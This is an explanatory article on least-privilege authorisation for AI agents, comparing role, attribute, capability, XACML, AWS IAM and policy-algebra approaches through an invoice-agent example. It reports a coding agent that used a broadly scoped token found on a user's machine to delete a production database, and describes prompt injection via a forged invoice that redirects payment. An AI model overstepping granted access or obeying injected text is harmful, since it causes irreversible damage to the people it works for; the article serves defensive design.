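# Least-privilege authorisation for individual AI agents: combining organisation policy with capability contracts

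## What does least privilege require of an AI agent?

Least privilege is the computer security principle that a person or program should have only the permissions needed for the current task. Organisations have long applied it to employees' accounts and ordinary software, and now have to apply it to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a database, a payment service or a mail server. One way is to check every action an agent proposes against an organisation policy and a capability contract. The organisation writes the policy, which covers all its agents or whole classes of them. The agent's developers write the contract, a machine-readable declaration of the operations, resources and limits within which that specific agent may act. The action goes ahead only if both permit it.

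An invoice agent at a hypothetical company reads invoices from suppliers, compares them with the company's purchase orders, pays the ones that match and writes to suppliers about the ones that don't.

### How text becomes action

A language model on its own produces only text. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes how that text leads to actions. The host, the program that runs the model, gives the model definitions of the available tools, typically a name, a description and the arguments each tool takes. The model produces a structured call, in this case perhaps the name of the payment tool followed by a supplier number and an amount. The host executes the call, using credentials the model never needs to see, and adds the result to the model's next input. Each proposed action is a request, specified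 by the agent, the operation, the resource, the arguments and the context.

The company can try to limit the agent by adding instructions to the text the model reads ("never pay an unregistered supplier") or by restricting what the host and the services behind it will execute. Instructions change which calls the model is likely to produce, while a permission applies to the call itself, whatever text led to it. This difference matters more because some of the text comes from strangers. Surapani and colleagues point out that an email inbox the agent reads is also a channel through which an attacker can send it instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. Even an agent that follows the company's instructions 999 times in 1,000 can do anything its permissions allow the one time it doesn't.

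In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a maker of software for car-rental businesses, while working on a task in the company's staging system, a test copy of the live one (AI Incident Database, *Railway API*). An account from Railway, PocketOS's infrastructure provider, traces the deletion to an access token with the widest scope Railway offers, which the agent found on the user's machine (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). The outage lasted more than 30 hours (Farrant, 2026, *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*). Railway recovered the data, but a written rule against destructive commands had failed to prevent the deletion.

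The agent's later explanation, which Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* quotes at length, is weak evidence of what caused the call. The rule it cites is more informative. That rule names irreversible commands in git, a version-control program, whereas the deletion went through Railway's web interface. Read literally, the rule may not have covered the deletion, but the token worked whether it did or not.

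### The principle of 1975

In the standard statement of least privilege, Saltzer and Schroeder state that every program and every user "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, 1975, quoted in Levchenko's university course *CSE 127*, 2017). Their main reason is that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces interactions among privileged programs, which makes improper uses less likely and leaves fewer programs to audit if one occurs. This reasoning doesn't assume that a program is malicious, so it also applies easily to an AI agent that makes a mistake.

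An agent's job is harder to define than a compiler's. A compiler's code fixes what the compiler is for, but an agent receives its job as text, and the job can differ from one run to the next. Somebody might ask an invoice agent to pay a batch of invoices on Monday and to look for duplicates on Tuesday. The second task needs no payment permission. A permission that the agent holds but does not need for its task is an excess permission. A contract that a developer writes once, to cover everything the agent might properly do, will therefore leave the agent with excess permissions in almost every run.

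Three of Saltzer and Schroeder's other principles apply to combining policy and contract. Under fail-safe defaults, now called default deny, access is refused unless a rule allows it. They favour this because a mistake in a rule that grants access tends to cause a refusal, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in a rule that excludes access tends to let something through, which can go unnoticed in normal use. If the invoice agent's developer forgets to list purchase orders, the agent fails on its first morning. If a security team that works only with prohibitions forgets to prohibit payroll data, the omission probably has no visible effect until somebody misuses the data.

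Separation of privilege is the idea that a lock needing two keys is more robust than a lock needing one, because different people can hold the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. A policy and a contract with different authors come close to this, with rules in place of keys. Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object. Surapani and colleagues apply it to agents by checking authorisation at each tool call instead of trusting a broad credential issued at the start.

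### Permission and authority

Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a permission as a particular form of allowed access, such as reading as opposed to writing. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, use "authority" for the effects a program can cause, either directly through its own permissions or indirectly through permitted interactions with other programs. A program's authority may therefore be much broader than its permissions. In Miller and Shapiro's example, Alice has permission to read a password file and Bob does not. If Alice is permitted to talk to Bob and sends him copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file without having permission, and neither has broken a rule.

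The invoice agent can be in Bob's position. Suppose company policy forbids it to email anyone outside the company, but its payment tool accepts a free-text reference that the supplier sees on a bank statement. Although the agent has no permission to email the supplier, it has the authority to send the supplier text in payment references.

Miller and Shapiro think it unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder's principle means least permission or least authority, and they regard the difference as enormous. For an agent, authority surely matters more, since damage consists of effects. One can write down and check permissions, but authority also depends on how every program involved behaves. Miller and Shapiro explain that the arrangement of permissions alone gives an analyst only a cautious bound: an effect is either impossible or "maybe" possible. Knowing how some of the programs behave tightens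 the bound. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of permission, authority and such bounds, which Miller's thesis had described informally.

Nobody can predict a language model well enough to rely on its good behaviour when setting a bound on what an agent might do, so it is safest to assume that the agent will use any path open to it. The ordinary code around the model is predictable enough to tighten that bound. For example, a payment tool that fills in the invoice number itself and accepts no reference text from the model closes the channel just described without changing the agent's permission to pay.

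### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

Programs often end up with excess authority that nobody granted on purpose. This usually comes from ambient authority, which a program can use simply because of where, or under whose account, it runs, without specifying the permission it relies on. Miller and Shapiro illustrate this with two Unix commands that copy a file. `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives `cp` two file names. Because `cp` must be able to open any file the user might name, it needs all of the user's access to the file system. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's shell opens the two files and passes them to `cat`, which needs no other access. A coding agent in a developer's terminal resembles `cp` because it can read whatever the developer can read. At PocketOS, that included a token in a file unrelated to the task.

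A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare that had a licence to write in its home directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler was entitled to write there, and the billing information was lost. Hardy's explanation is that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user, and had no way to specify which it meant to use for each file.

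Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, connect confused deputies with systems that separate the name of a resource from the authority to use it. Tool-using agents commonly work this way. The model can only name things, such as a supplier number or a file path, and the host supplies the authority. Anyone who influences the names can then direct that authority. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which untrusted content uses the human user's authority. An example would be a forged invoice that asks for payment to a different account.

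Least privilege reduces what a forger can gain, but it doesn't prevent the confusion, because the invoice agent still needs to make payments. If the agent may pay only registered suppliers, the forger can't get it to pay a different account.

### Levels at which privilege can narrow

There are several points at which a company can take privilege away from an agent, and they differ in how much they achieve.

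- It can choose which tools the model sees. The invoice agent has no use for a payroll tool, so the host can leave the definition out. Fewer visible tools should mean fewer mistaken calls. But hiding a tool does not disable it: a model can produce a call to a tool that nobody showed it, and a careless host will execute the call.
- It can choose which tools the agent may call. The agent might see a tool for registering new suppliers, and tell a colleague that a supplier is missing, while the host refuses any attempt by the agent to use it.
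- It can restrict the arguments. "May make payments" and "may pay registered suppliers up to €2,000" are permissions for the same tool, with very different consequences on a bad day.
- It can limit the data that comes back. A query about one invoice can return the amount and the purchase-order number without the supplier's whole file. The agent then has less to leak, and the model takes in less text from outside.

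Limiting which tools an agent can use restricts it less when those tools are general. The PocketOS deletion was a single command-line request to Railway's interface, and an agent permitted to use a command line is permitted to do a very wide range of things. For such a tool, nearly all the restrictions have to be placed on the arguments or the credentials.

Railway's credentials can be narrowed in more than one way. Abdelwahab lists account, workspace and project tokens, which differ in how many resources they reach. A customer can restrict a project token to one environment, such as staging. A fourth kind, for third-party applications acting on behalf of a user, carries granular permissions that the user has explicitly granted. A token for the staging environment alone would presumably have kept the agent away from production, but it is less clear that it would have stopped the agent from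 deleting things within staging. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said in the post that Financial Express quotes that the token existed only to add and remove web domains, and that he had no idea it could delete storage volumes. No machine compared the token's permissions with the purpose he had in mind.

Even tight limits on single calls do not restrict what those calls add up to. An agent with a limit of €2,000 per payment can still spend €40,000 by making twenty payments. Surapani and colleagues count aggregation bounds, which limit the combined effect of individually acceptable actions, among the main unsolved problems in the field.

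### Why the rules need two authors

No single author is well placed to write down all these limits. A security team knows the organisation's restrictions, such as which data must stay inside and how large a payment can be before a person has to look at it, but it generally does not know whether the invoice agent needs delivery notes to do its matching. The agent's developer knows that, but may not know why the company restricts external email. *The Structure of Authority* (Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro, 2004) made a similar argument about software long before AI agents. It argues that security as a separate concern fails to close the gap between principle and practice because it works without knowledge of what least authority is. It also criticises developers for commonly granting excess authority for the sake of functionality.

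Hardy's experience at Tymshare suggests that it is hard to write central rules that anticipate every program's needs. Each clause that allowed files to be opened in some class of situations created holes in previously secure programs, and each restriction broke legitimate programs. When he last wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

A security team could interview the developers and write everything itself, which is probably the better plan for five agents. This gets harder as agents and tools multiply. One study that Surapani and colleagues cite found 177,436 agent tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026, in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. Writing the rules in terms of roles or attributes, as established access-control models do, doesn't give the security team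 the developers' knowledge of their agents. Having developers declare what their agents need doesn't protect against carelessness, because an agent whose developer declares far more than it needs will get as much of it as the organisation's rules allow.

"Capability" has an older meaning that can cause confusion here. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines it as an unforgeable ticket that proves the right of access when presented. A capability contract, by contrast, is a declaration that has no effect until some component checks requests against it.

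The invoice agent is subject to three sources of rules, or rule layers. These include the policy for all agents and a per-agent policy, which the security team wrote for this agent alone.

| Rule layer | Author | Reading | Payments | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation policy | Security team | Finance records | Up to €10,000 | Forbidden outside the company |
| Per-agent policy | Security team | No change | Up to €5,000 | No change |
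| Capability contract | Developer | Invoices and purchase orders | Registered suppliers, up to €2,000 | Registered suppliers |

For reading and payments, the contract permits less than the organisation would allow. The two conflict over email, because the developer has declared that the agent needs to write to registered suppliers, who are outside the company, and the security team forbids external mail. Both positions are sensible, since asking a supplier for a missing purchase-order number is ordinary invoice work and banning external mail is an ordinary precaution against leaks. Enforcing the ban will cause false denials, which are refusals of requests that the agent's task legitimately needs, but letting the contract override the ban would allow any developer to escape the organisation's policy by declaring a need.

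## What do existing access-control models contribute?

Companies had conflicts like the one over supplier email long before they had agents, because their rules came from several authors. Each established access-control model deals with part of this problem. One request is enough to compare the models. The invoice agent proposes to pay €1,800 to a registered supplier for an invoice that matches a purchase order, which all three rule layers permit. A useful model should also permit this payment, but refuse it if the amount is €9,000 or the payee is not a registered supplier.

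### Roles

In role-based access control, an administrator gives permissions to a role, such as accounts-payable clerk, and then assigns the role to users. When someone changes jobs, the administrator replaces their role instead of revising a long list of individual permissions. To decide the payment request, the system checks whether any of the agent's roles includes the operation "make payment". The agent has the clerk role, which includes that operation, so the payment goes ahead.

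A plain role would also allow a payment of €9,000, because it covers an operation on a kind of resource and ignores arguments such as the amount. The company could create one role for payers up to €2,000 and another for payers up to €5,000, and then split each by type of supplier. But it would soon have nearly as many roles as agents, and a role held by only one agent saves no work compared with giving that agent its permissions directly.

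Roles are more useful for the organisation policy, which has to cover whole classes of agents. A rule for the finance role will apply to any agent later given that role, without an edit. Roles also support separation of duty, which bars anyone from holding two roles that are dangerous together. If no agent can hold both the role that registers suppliers and the role that pays them, a forged invoice can't lead one agent to register a fraudster and then pay him. A check on individual calls would have trouble catching this because each call looks ordinary.

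The main difficulty with roles is that they describe stable job functions, while an agent's job differs from run to run. Standard versions of role-based access control let a user activate only some roles for a session, so the host could activate the payment role only for runs that involve payments. If the language model chooses which roles to activate, any text that misleads it can also make it activate the payment role. It is safer to leave the choice to a scheduler or to the employee who starts the run.

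### Attributes

Attribute-based access control decides by conditions on the agent, the resource, the operation and the circumstances. A rule for the invoice agent might be:

`permit if agent = invoice-agent and operation = pay and payee.status = registered and amount <= 2000`

The system takes the amount from the call, looks up the payee in the supplier register and finds every condition true. If the amount were €9,000, the last condition would fail. Most limits in a capability contract are easiest to write in this form.

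Whether such a rule is safe depends on where its attributes come from. The register is a reasonable source as long as the agent can't write to it. The language model can safely supply the amount here, because the payment service will pay exactly that amount. A "purpose" attribute is riskier. A rule that permits payments for "matched invoices" gives no protection if the model fills in the purpose, because a forged invoice that gets the model to pay can also get it to state the permitted purpose. The finance system would have to match the invoices and supply the result.

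Attributes can also describe what has happened so far. A condition on the day's total would stop the agent that makes twenty payments of €2,000, provided some component keeps the total and updates it before each new decision. If the agent sends all twenty requests at once and each check reads the same old total, all twenty pass.

This flexibility makes auditing harder. An auditor can read what each agent may do directly from its roles, whereas permissions based on attributes depend on the supplier register and the current time. A clerk who marks a supplier as registered therefore widens the agent's permissions without changing a rule. A related model, relationship-based control, bases access on links such as "is the account manager of", which matter mostly when an agent acts for a particular user.

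### Central rules and local owners

Under discretionary access control, the owner of a resource decides who may use it, while under mandatory access control, a central authority sets rules that owners can't relax. Suppose the finance manager owns the payment service and has given the agent access. With discretionary control alone, the agent can pay €1,800 or €50,000. If the organisation adds its €10,000 limit as a mandatory rule, the agent can still pay €1,800, but the manager can no longer authorise a payment of €12,000.

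The combined scheme bases the relation between its layers on the distinction between mandatory and discretionary access control, treating the organisation policy as mandatory and the developer's contract as discretionary. On this reading, the ban on external email applies regardless of what the developer has declared, so the agent can't email its suppliers.

Mandatory control has traditionally included rules on where information can flow, as well as a central veto. In its military form, every document and program has a secrecy level, and a program can't read anything above its own level or write to anything below it. The write rule guards against Trojan horses, which do useful work for their user while serving somebody else. An agent that has read a malicious email can behave in much the same way. Applied strictly, the write rule would close the payment-reference channel, because an agent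 that had read confidential finance records couldn't send a supplier any text by any route.

The invoice agent's job includes writing to suppliers about amounts in those records, so somebody would have to define exceptions to the secrecy levels, and leaks would then go through those exceptions. For this agent, the central veto is probably worth having everywhere, but secrecy levels are probably worth having only for data it never needs to discuss with outsiders, such as payroll.

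### Capabilities and macaroons

*Early Capability Architectures* traces the word "capability", in its older sense of an unforgeable ticket, to a design for a hypothetical operating system that Dennis and Van Horn of MIT published in 1966. In that design, each computation has a list of capabilities. Each capability points to an object, such as a segment of memory, and specifies the permitted uses, such as reading without writing. A program refers to an object by its position in the list, so it can't name an object that it isn't allowed to use. A computation can also set up an inferior computation and grant it capabilities from its own list, with narrower access if needed, but it can't grant anything that its own list doesn't imply. This property, that authority can shrink but not grow as it is passed on, is called attenuation.

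A payment service that works this way checks that the ticket is genuine and that it allows a payment of €1,800 to this supplier, without looking up who is asking.

Macaroons bring the idea to web services. A macaroon is a credential to which any holder can add caveats, conditions that must be true of every request made with it. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, construct it from a keyed hash, written MAC(key, message) below. This function produces a short code that nobody can compute without the key and from which nobody can work back to the key. For the invoice agent, it could work like this:

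1. The payment service picks a secret key `k` and an identifier `id`, and computes `s0 = MAC(k, id)`. It adds its first caveat by computing `s1 = MAC(s0, "amount <= 10000")`. It gives the security team the identifier, the caveat and `s1`, and keeps `s0` to itself.
2. The security team adds its limit for this agent: `s2 = MAC(s1, "amount <= 5000")`.
3. The developer adds two caveats from the contract: `s3 = MAC(s2, "payee is registered")` and `s4 = MAC(s3, "amount <= 2000")`.
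4. The host sends the payment request together with the identifier, the list of caveats and `s4`. The payment service knows `k`, so it can recompute the whole chain and compare the result with `s4`. If they agree, it tests each caveat against the request.

Anyone who holds `s4` can add another caveat, because `s4` is the key for the next step. To remove the last caveat, the holder would need `s3`, which can't be recovered from `s4`. Where several caveats concern the same attribute, all of them must hold, so the three amounts produce a limit of €2,000 without anybody comparing them. The credential therefore permits only what all three layers allow. Before a run, the host could add a caveat that names a single invoice, which would bring the agent closer to least privilege than a contract written once by a developer.

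The payment service can test only conditions it can observe, and it may be unable to tell whether an invoice matches a purchase order. Macaroons handle such conditions with third-party caveats, which require proof from another service. In Birgisson and colleagues' running example, a forum holds a macaroon for a range of data at a storage service. The forum derives a narrower macaroon that lets a user called Bob read a single item if an authentication service confirms his login. The storage service needs no relationship with the authentication service and never receives Bob's name.

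To arrange this, the forum creates a fresh key and puts two encrypted copies of it in the caveat. One is encrypted for the authentication service, along with the condition to check. The other is encrypted under the macaroon's current signature, so that the storage service can recover the key. Once the authentication service has checked the condition, it uses the key to sign a second macaroon, called a discharge, which can have its own caveats, such as an expiry a few minutes away. Bob's software binds the discharge to the original macaroon before sending both, because otherwise a malicious site that tricked the software into sending a request could reuse the discharge. The invoice agent's macaroon would require a discharge from the purchasing system, which would confirm the match without relying on anything the language model had written.

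Birgisson and colleagues find that macaroons have no real advantage over SPKI/SDSI, an older and very flexible system of public-key certificates, except efficiency and ease of adoption. Only the service that created a macaroon can verify it, because doing so requires the secret key, although their paper outlines a public-key variant without this restriction.

Macaroons are also bearer credentials, so anyone who copies one can use it within its caveats. An agent that reads files and sends messages could leak a macaroon, so the host should hold it and keep it out of the model's context. An attacker could still trick the agent into misusing the macaroon's authority (the confused-deputy problem), but the caveats limit the damage.

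Central policy changes take longer to affect credentials that have already been issued. If the security team lowers the agent's limit to €1,000 at noon, a central check applies the new limit to the next request, but a macaroon issued that morning with a €2,000 limit keeps that limit until it expires. Birgisson and colleagues call revocation a long-standing challenge for credentials of this kind. Their remedies include macaroons that last only seconds and caveats that require fresh proof from a revocation service.

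If Railway's tokens had been macaroons, PocketOS could have blocked the deletion by adding a caveat that limited its token to adding and removing web domains. It would not have had to wait for Railway to offer a narrower type of token.

### Decision points and enforcement points

If the payment tool had all these rules in its own code, every change of limit would require a new release of the tool. Samarati and De Capitani di Vimercati distinguish an access-control policy from the mechanism, the low-level software and hardware functions that implement it, and they argue that separating the two makes the requirements independent of their implementation. XACML, the eXtensible Access Control Markup Language, turns this separation into an architecture. It is a standard from the industry consortium OASIS, and companies use it mainly for attribute-based rules. The payment request would pass through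 it as follows:

1. The enforcement point intercepts the agent's call and holds it. It sends the decision point a description of the request: the agent, the operation, the resource, the arguments and the context.
2. The decision point finds the policies that apply. If it lacks an attribute, such as the supplier's status, it gets the value from an information point connected to the supplier register.
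3. The decision point returns one of four verdicts: permit, deny, not applicable (no rule covers the request) or indeterminate (an error prevented a proper evaluation). If several policies apply, a combining algorithm reduces their verdicts to one.
4. The enforcement point releases the payment or blocks it. A verdict can come with an obligation, such as writing a log entry, and an enforcement point that can't carry out the obligation must refuse the request.

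People write the rules at a separate administration point. The security team and the developer can each maintain their own policy there, and the two policies are combined only at the decision point. Neither has to edit the other's rules or change the payment tool.

Under default deny, the enforcement point has to refuse a request on three of the four verdicts: "deny", "not applicable" and "indeterminate". If it blocks only on "deny", it will allow payments to unknown payees whenever the supplier register is down, because the verdict is then "indeterminate".

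For agents, a larger gap is that the architecture governs only the calls that reach an enforcement point. An enforcement point in front of PocketOS's coding agent might have detected only that the agent was using a command line, which it was allowed to do. A decision point also doesn't normally receive the text that led to a call. If a forged invoice gets an agent to pay a registered supplier €1,800 that the company doesn't owe, the request looks the same as a legitimate one.

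### How AWS stacks its limits

Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs the closest thing to the combined scheme that is already in wide use. Its permission system, Identity and Access Management (IAM), lets customers attach an identity-based policy to a user or to a role. A role in IAM is an identity that a program assumes temporarily, and the program then works in a session of that role. The identity-based policy grants permissions, and other types of policy cap them:

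- Service control policies (SCPs) cap what users and roles can do across whole accounts in an organisation.
- Resource control policies (RCPs) do the same for access to the resources in those accounts.
- A permissions boundary caps a single user or role.
- A session policy caps a single session.

A cap grants nothing by itself. In an example from AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities*, a user called Shirley has a boundary that permits storage, monitoring and virtual machine services. Her identity-based policy permits her to create new users, an operation in a different service. She can do nothing, because the boundary and the policy have no operation in common.

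AWS (2025), in draft documentation for its European Sovereign Cloud, sets out how the system evaluates a request:

1. It starts from a refusal, except for the account's root user, who has full access.
2. It collects every policy that applies and looks for an explicit deny, a statement that prohibits the request. One is enough to end the evaluation with a refusal.
3. It looks for an allow in the RCPs. A default RCP that allows everything is always present and customers can't detach it, so in practice RCPs restrict access only through explicit denials.
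4. It looks for an allow in the SCPs, if the account has any. Without one, it refuses.
5. It checks whether the resource has a policy of its own. Depending on whom that policy names, an allow here can end the evaluation with a permission.
6. It looks for an allow in the identity-based policy, and refuses if there is none.
7. It does the same for the permissions boundary, if one exists.
8. It does the same for the session policy, if one exists.

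AWS uses the term "implicit deny" when a request fails because no statement allows it. Apart from step 5, the result is the intersection of what the policies allow, minus anything explicitly denied.

For the invoice agent, the SCPs would hold the organisation policy, the boundary would hold the per-agent policy, and the contract could go into the identity-based policy or the session policy. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, its guidance for customers who run agents, recommends a similar division. Broad limits go in the role and its boundary, limits for a single operation go in the session policy, and limits that depend on the human user go in that user's identity. The guidance also recommends sessions of 15 to 60 minutes and warns against widening an agent's permissions after every access error without investigating whether the agent should have had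 access.

However, IAM alone would not be enough to authorise the €1,800 payment. IAM policies can control whether the agent's role may call the payment function, but they don't examine the amount passed to it. The payment tool, or a gateway in front of it, has to check the €2,000 limit.

IAM is better at dividing work between two policy authors. In a longer example in the boundaries documentation, an administrator, María, wants a colleague, Zhang, to create users and choose their permissions. She writes a boundary for the new users, and IAM blocks Zhang from creating a user without attaching it. He can't edit or remove the boundary. Zhang therefore chooses each user's permissions within the limit María set, roughly as a developer would work within limits set by a security team.

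In an AWS example, Zhang can create a user who has access to storage that Zhang himself can't reach. Attenuation would prevent this, because people could pass on only authority they already had. The AWS arrangement seems to suit capability contracts better, because a developer who builds an invoice agent shouldn't need the right to make payments.

### The exceptions for resource-based policies

Step 5 complicates this picture because whoever controls a resource, such as a storage bucket or a stored password, can attach a policy to it that names who may use it. Within one account, AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* describes the result as the union of identity-based and resource-based permissions. AWS's *Policy evaluation for requests within a single account* (2025) explains that a request therefore succeeds even when only one of the two allows it. The exceptions are policies that control who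 may assume a role and policies on encryption keys, which must always allow the request themselves.

Depending on the principal it names, a resource-based policy can also allow a request that a permissions boundary or session policy doesn't.

| The resource's policy grants access to | Does an implicit deny in the boundary still block the request? | Does an implicit deny in the session policy still block it? |
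|---|---|---|
| An IAM user | No | Not applicable |
| A role | Yes | Yes |
| One particular session of a role | No | No |
| A federated user session (temporary credentials derived from an IAM user's) | No | No |

If the resource's policy names everyone and then uses a condition to select a role, neither the boundary nor the session policy limits the grant.

AWS illustrates the effect with a user called Nikhil, whose boundary doesn't mention the service that stores secrets. He can still read a secret if a policy attached to it allows him to. But the boundary explicitly denies access to a bucket of logs, so he can't access that bucket even if its own policy allows it.

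A company that relies on a boundary should therefore explicitly deny the operations it wants to prohibit, since leaving them off the list of permitted operations is not enough. SCPs are harder to get around, because AWS refuses a request that they don't allow before it considers the resource's policy. Agents on AWS typically run under roles. If the contract is the role's identity-based policy, anyone who can edit a resource's policy can give the role access that the contract never declared. A contract written as a session policy limits grants to the role, but not grants to the particular session.

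### An algebra for separate authors

Showing that a boundary can leak took a table and a worked example, but a more formal approach can show this kind of leak in a single line. *An algebra for composing access control policies* (Bonatti, De Capitani di Vimercati and Samarati, 2002) develops a notation for combining policies that different authorities write independently, possibly in different languages. The notation had appeared earlier in *A Modular Approach to Composing Access Control Policies* (Bonatti et al., 2000), which sets out the operators, examples and proofs.

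They objected that existing practice made administrators merge everyone's rules into one specification, which is error-prone and prevents the people who wrote the rules from maintaining their own parts. In one of their examples, a system that grants only what its rules permit is merged with one that grants whatever its rules don't prohibit. The merged system grants everything the second system doesn't prohibit, regardless of the first system's rules. A security team that writes only prohibitions would produce the second kind of policy, so merging its rules and a developer's contract into one file could leave the contract with no effect.

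In the algebra, a policy is simply the set of accesses it permits. Each access is a triple of subject, object and action, so for payments the amount has to be part of the action ("pay €1,800"). The main operators are:

- `P1 + P2`, the union: either policy is enough.
- `P1 & P2`, the intersection: both must permit the access.
- `P1 - P2`, which removes from the first policy whatever the second contains.
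- `P ^ c`, which keeps only the part of a policy that satisfies condition `c`, so that a librarian's policy, for example, can grant nothing but reading.
- `o(P1, P2, P3)`, the override, defined as `(P1 - P3) + (P2 & P3)`: within the area `P3`, the second policy replaces the first.

The company's scheme is `Organisation & Agent & Contract`. The paper also defines templates, which are expressions with a gap for a policy that doesn't exist yet. If the contract is the gap, a one-line proof shows that no developer will ever exceed the organisation policy, whatever the contract contains, because an intersection is always a subset of each of its parts. The security team can prove this once, before anybody has written a contract.

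Bonatti and colleagues prove similar guarantees for a hospital, where several departments grant access to records and patients must consent to the release of laboratory tests. When the override operator is restricted to laboratory tests, a test can be accessed exactly when both the hospital and the patient permit it. They also show how easily such a guarantee fails. In `X + ((Y ^ c) & Z)`, the policy `Z` can block what `Y` grants in the area `c`, but nothing confines `X` to other areas, so `X` can grant an access in `c` that `Z` refuses.

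The AWS exception has the same shape. For an agent that runs under a role, the part of the evaluation below the organisation's controls comes out roughly as:

`SessionGrants + ((Identity + RoleGrants) & Boundary & SessionPolicy)`

`RoleGrants` are the permissions that the resources' own policies grant to the role, and `SessionGrants` are those they grant to the particular session. AWS intersects the whole expression with the SCPs and RCPs, then subtracts the explicit denials. `SessionGrants` is outside the brackets, so neither the boundary nor the session policy limits it.

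Some policies, such as a manager's case-by-case approvals, can't be written out as a set in advance. The algebra treats these as black boxes that the system queries when a request arrives. The company can compile the stable parts of its rules beforehand and query only the approvals at the time of payment.

The notation doesn't tell a company which operator to choose. `Organisation & Contract` blocks the agent's email to suppliers, while an override for supplier email would let the contract prevail, and both are well-formed. The triples also don't record past actions, so a set that permits one payment of €2,000 also permits the next nineteen. Later algebras mostly added expressive power. *An algebra for fine-grained integration of XACML policies* includes a proof of completeness, and *D-algebra for composing access control policy decisions* presents an algebra that can express any possible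 table of decisions and is still efficient to compute.

The table below matches each model to the layer it suits best.

| Model | Layer it suits | What it supplies | What it lacks for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-based control | Organisation policy | Classes of agents, separation of duty | Limits on arguments, a job that changes with each run |
| Attribute-based control | Per-agent policy and contract | Limits on amounts, payees and times | A trustworthy source for attributes such as purpose |
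| Mandatory control | Organisation policy | A ceiling that developers can't raise | A clean way to let necessary text out |
| Capabilities, including macaroons | Contract, narrowed to a single task | Credentials that holders can only narrow | Fast central changes, protection against copying |
| XACML architecture | All layers | One point that decides and another that blocks | Control over calls that bypass the enforcement point |
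| AWS policy types | SCPs for the organisation, boundary for the agent, session policy for the contract | A working stack of ceilings | Limits on amounts inside a call |
| Policy algebra | The combination of the layers | Guarantees that hold for any contract | Memory of earlier requests |

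## What does a capability contract say, and which parts of it can be enforced?

In the policy algebra, a contract is simply the set of accesses it permits. A developer can't list every acceptable payment one by one, so the contract has to describe the set in a form that people can review and a decision point can evaluate. The invoice agent's contract might look like this:

```
contract: invoice-agent
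version:  1.2.0
owner:    head of accounts payable
expires:  2027-03-31

allow read
  resource: invoices, purchase orders

allow pay
  resource: accounts of registered suppliers
  limit:    amount <= 2000 EUR
  budget:   12000 EUR per day
  approval: accounts-payable clerk, if the supplier's
            bank details changed in the last 30 days

allow email
  resource: addresses on file for registered suppliers
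  budget:   40 messages per day
```

The budgets, the approval condition and the expiry date are new here. The rest is what the developer had already declared.

### The fields

The operation is a kind of effect, such as paying, not a tool name. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026), a method for specifying and testing company agents, keeps tool names out of the contract. Separate engineering files link tools to the contract's rules, and the contract never refers to those files, so engineers can rename a tool without changing the contract. These links need as much care as the contract. If someone adds a direct-debit tool and doesn't link it to a rule, default deny refuses its calls. But if they link it to `read` by mistake, an agent with read permission can use it to move money.

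The resource is what the operation acts on. A limit is a test on the arguments of one call, so the decision point can usually apply it using that call alone. A budget covers many calls, so it depends on a running total. A budget also needs a clearly named unit. *MAS-Lab* (2026), a framework for specifying systems of several agents, gives an example in which one agent may cost at most $0.50 and use at most 4,000 tokens. Those figures limit the cost of running the agent, but the agent could still make large payments while staying within them.

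A permission can require a person's approval. The clerk has to approve the exact request, including the supplier, account and amount, because otherwise the agent could get approval for €200 and then pay €2,000. Like a "purpose" attribute, the approval also has to reach the decision point through a channel the language model can't write to.

Expiry ends the permissions without anybody having to remember to withdraw them. But if the owner forgets to renew the contract, the agent stops paying suppliers on 1 April.

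The owner's name doesn't affect any decision, but the security team can use it to find out whom to ask. The version lets an auditor find out which rules applied when a payment went through. Song adds a status (draft, approved or deprecated) that the review process sets and the contract's author can't. A decision point should presumably load only approved contracts. Song also allows limits that change often to be kept in a separate file, if the contract specifies the file's exact version. Otherwise, someone could raise the payment limit by editing the file after the reviewers had approved the contract.

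### Request, ceiling or promise

"Pay registered suppliers up to €2,000" can mean different things depending on who uses the sentence and when.

A €2,000 payment limit in a capability contract can be a request, a ceiling or a promise. If it is a request, the developer is asking for permission to make payments up to that amount, and nothing happens until somebody grants it. A ceiling grants nothing, but it blocks any payment above €2,000, whatever the other rule layers allow. A promise states that the agent will keep its payments within €2,000. It holds only as far as the agent behaves as described, and somebody has to check whether it did.

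The combined scheme relies on the contract to limit what the agent may do. The organisation policy would let the agent pay €10,000, but the contract prevents this. The contract's email clause can't override the policy's ban on external mail, so including it does no harm. It is also useful as a request, because the security team can read it before deployment and see that the agent's job needs external mail, which the policy forbids.

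A promise about an agent's behaviour, even one written in formal logic, is a poor substitute for a limit on what the agent is authorised to do. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes contracts made up of an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee about the agent. In its example, the assumption (`A`) is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation information, and the guarantee (`G`) is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. In the general theory of such contracts, a component is not bound by its guarantee when its assumption fails. If the policy service is down and the agent issues a refund anyway, it has not violated the contract. An authorisation rule must refuse the refund in that situation, so it needs `A and G`, whereas the contract requires only `A implies G`.

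### A permission as a test on arguments

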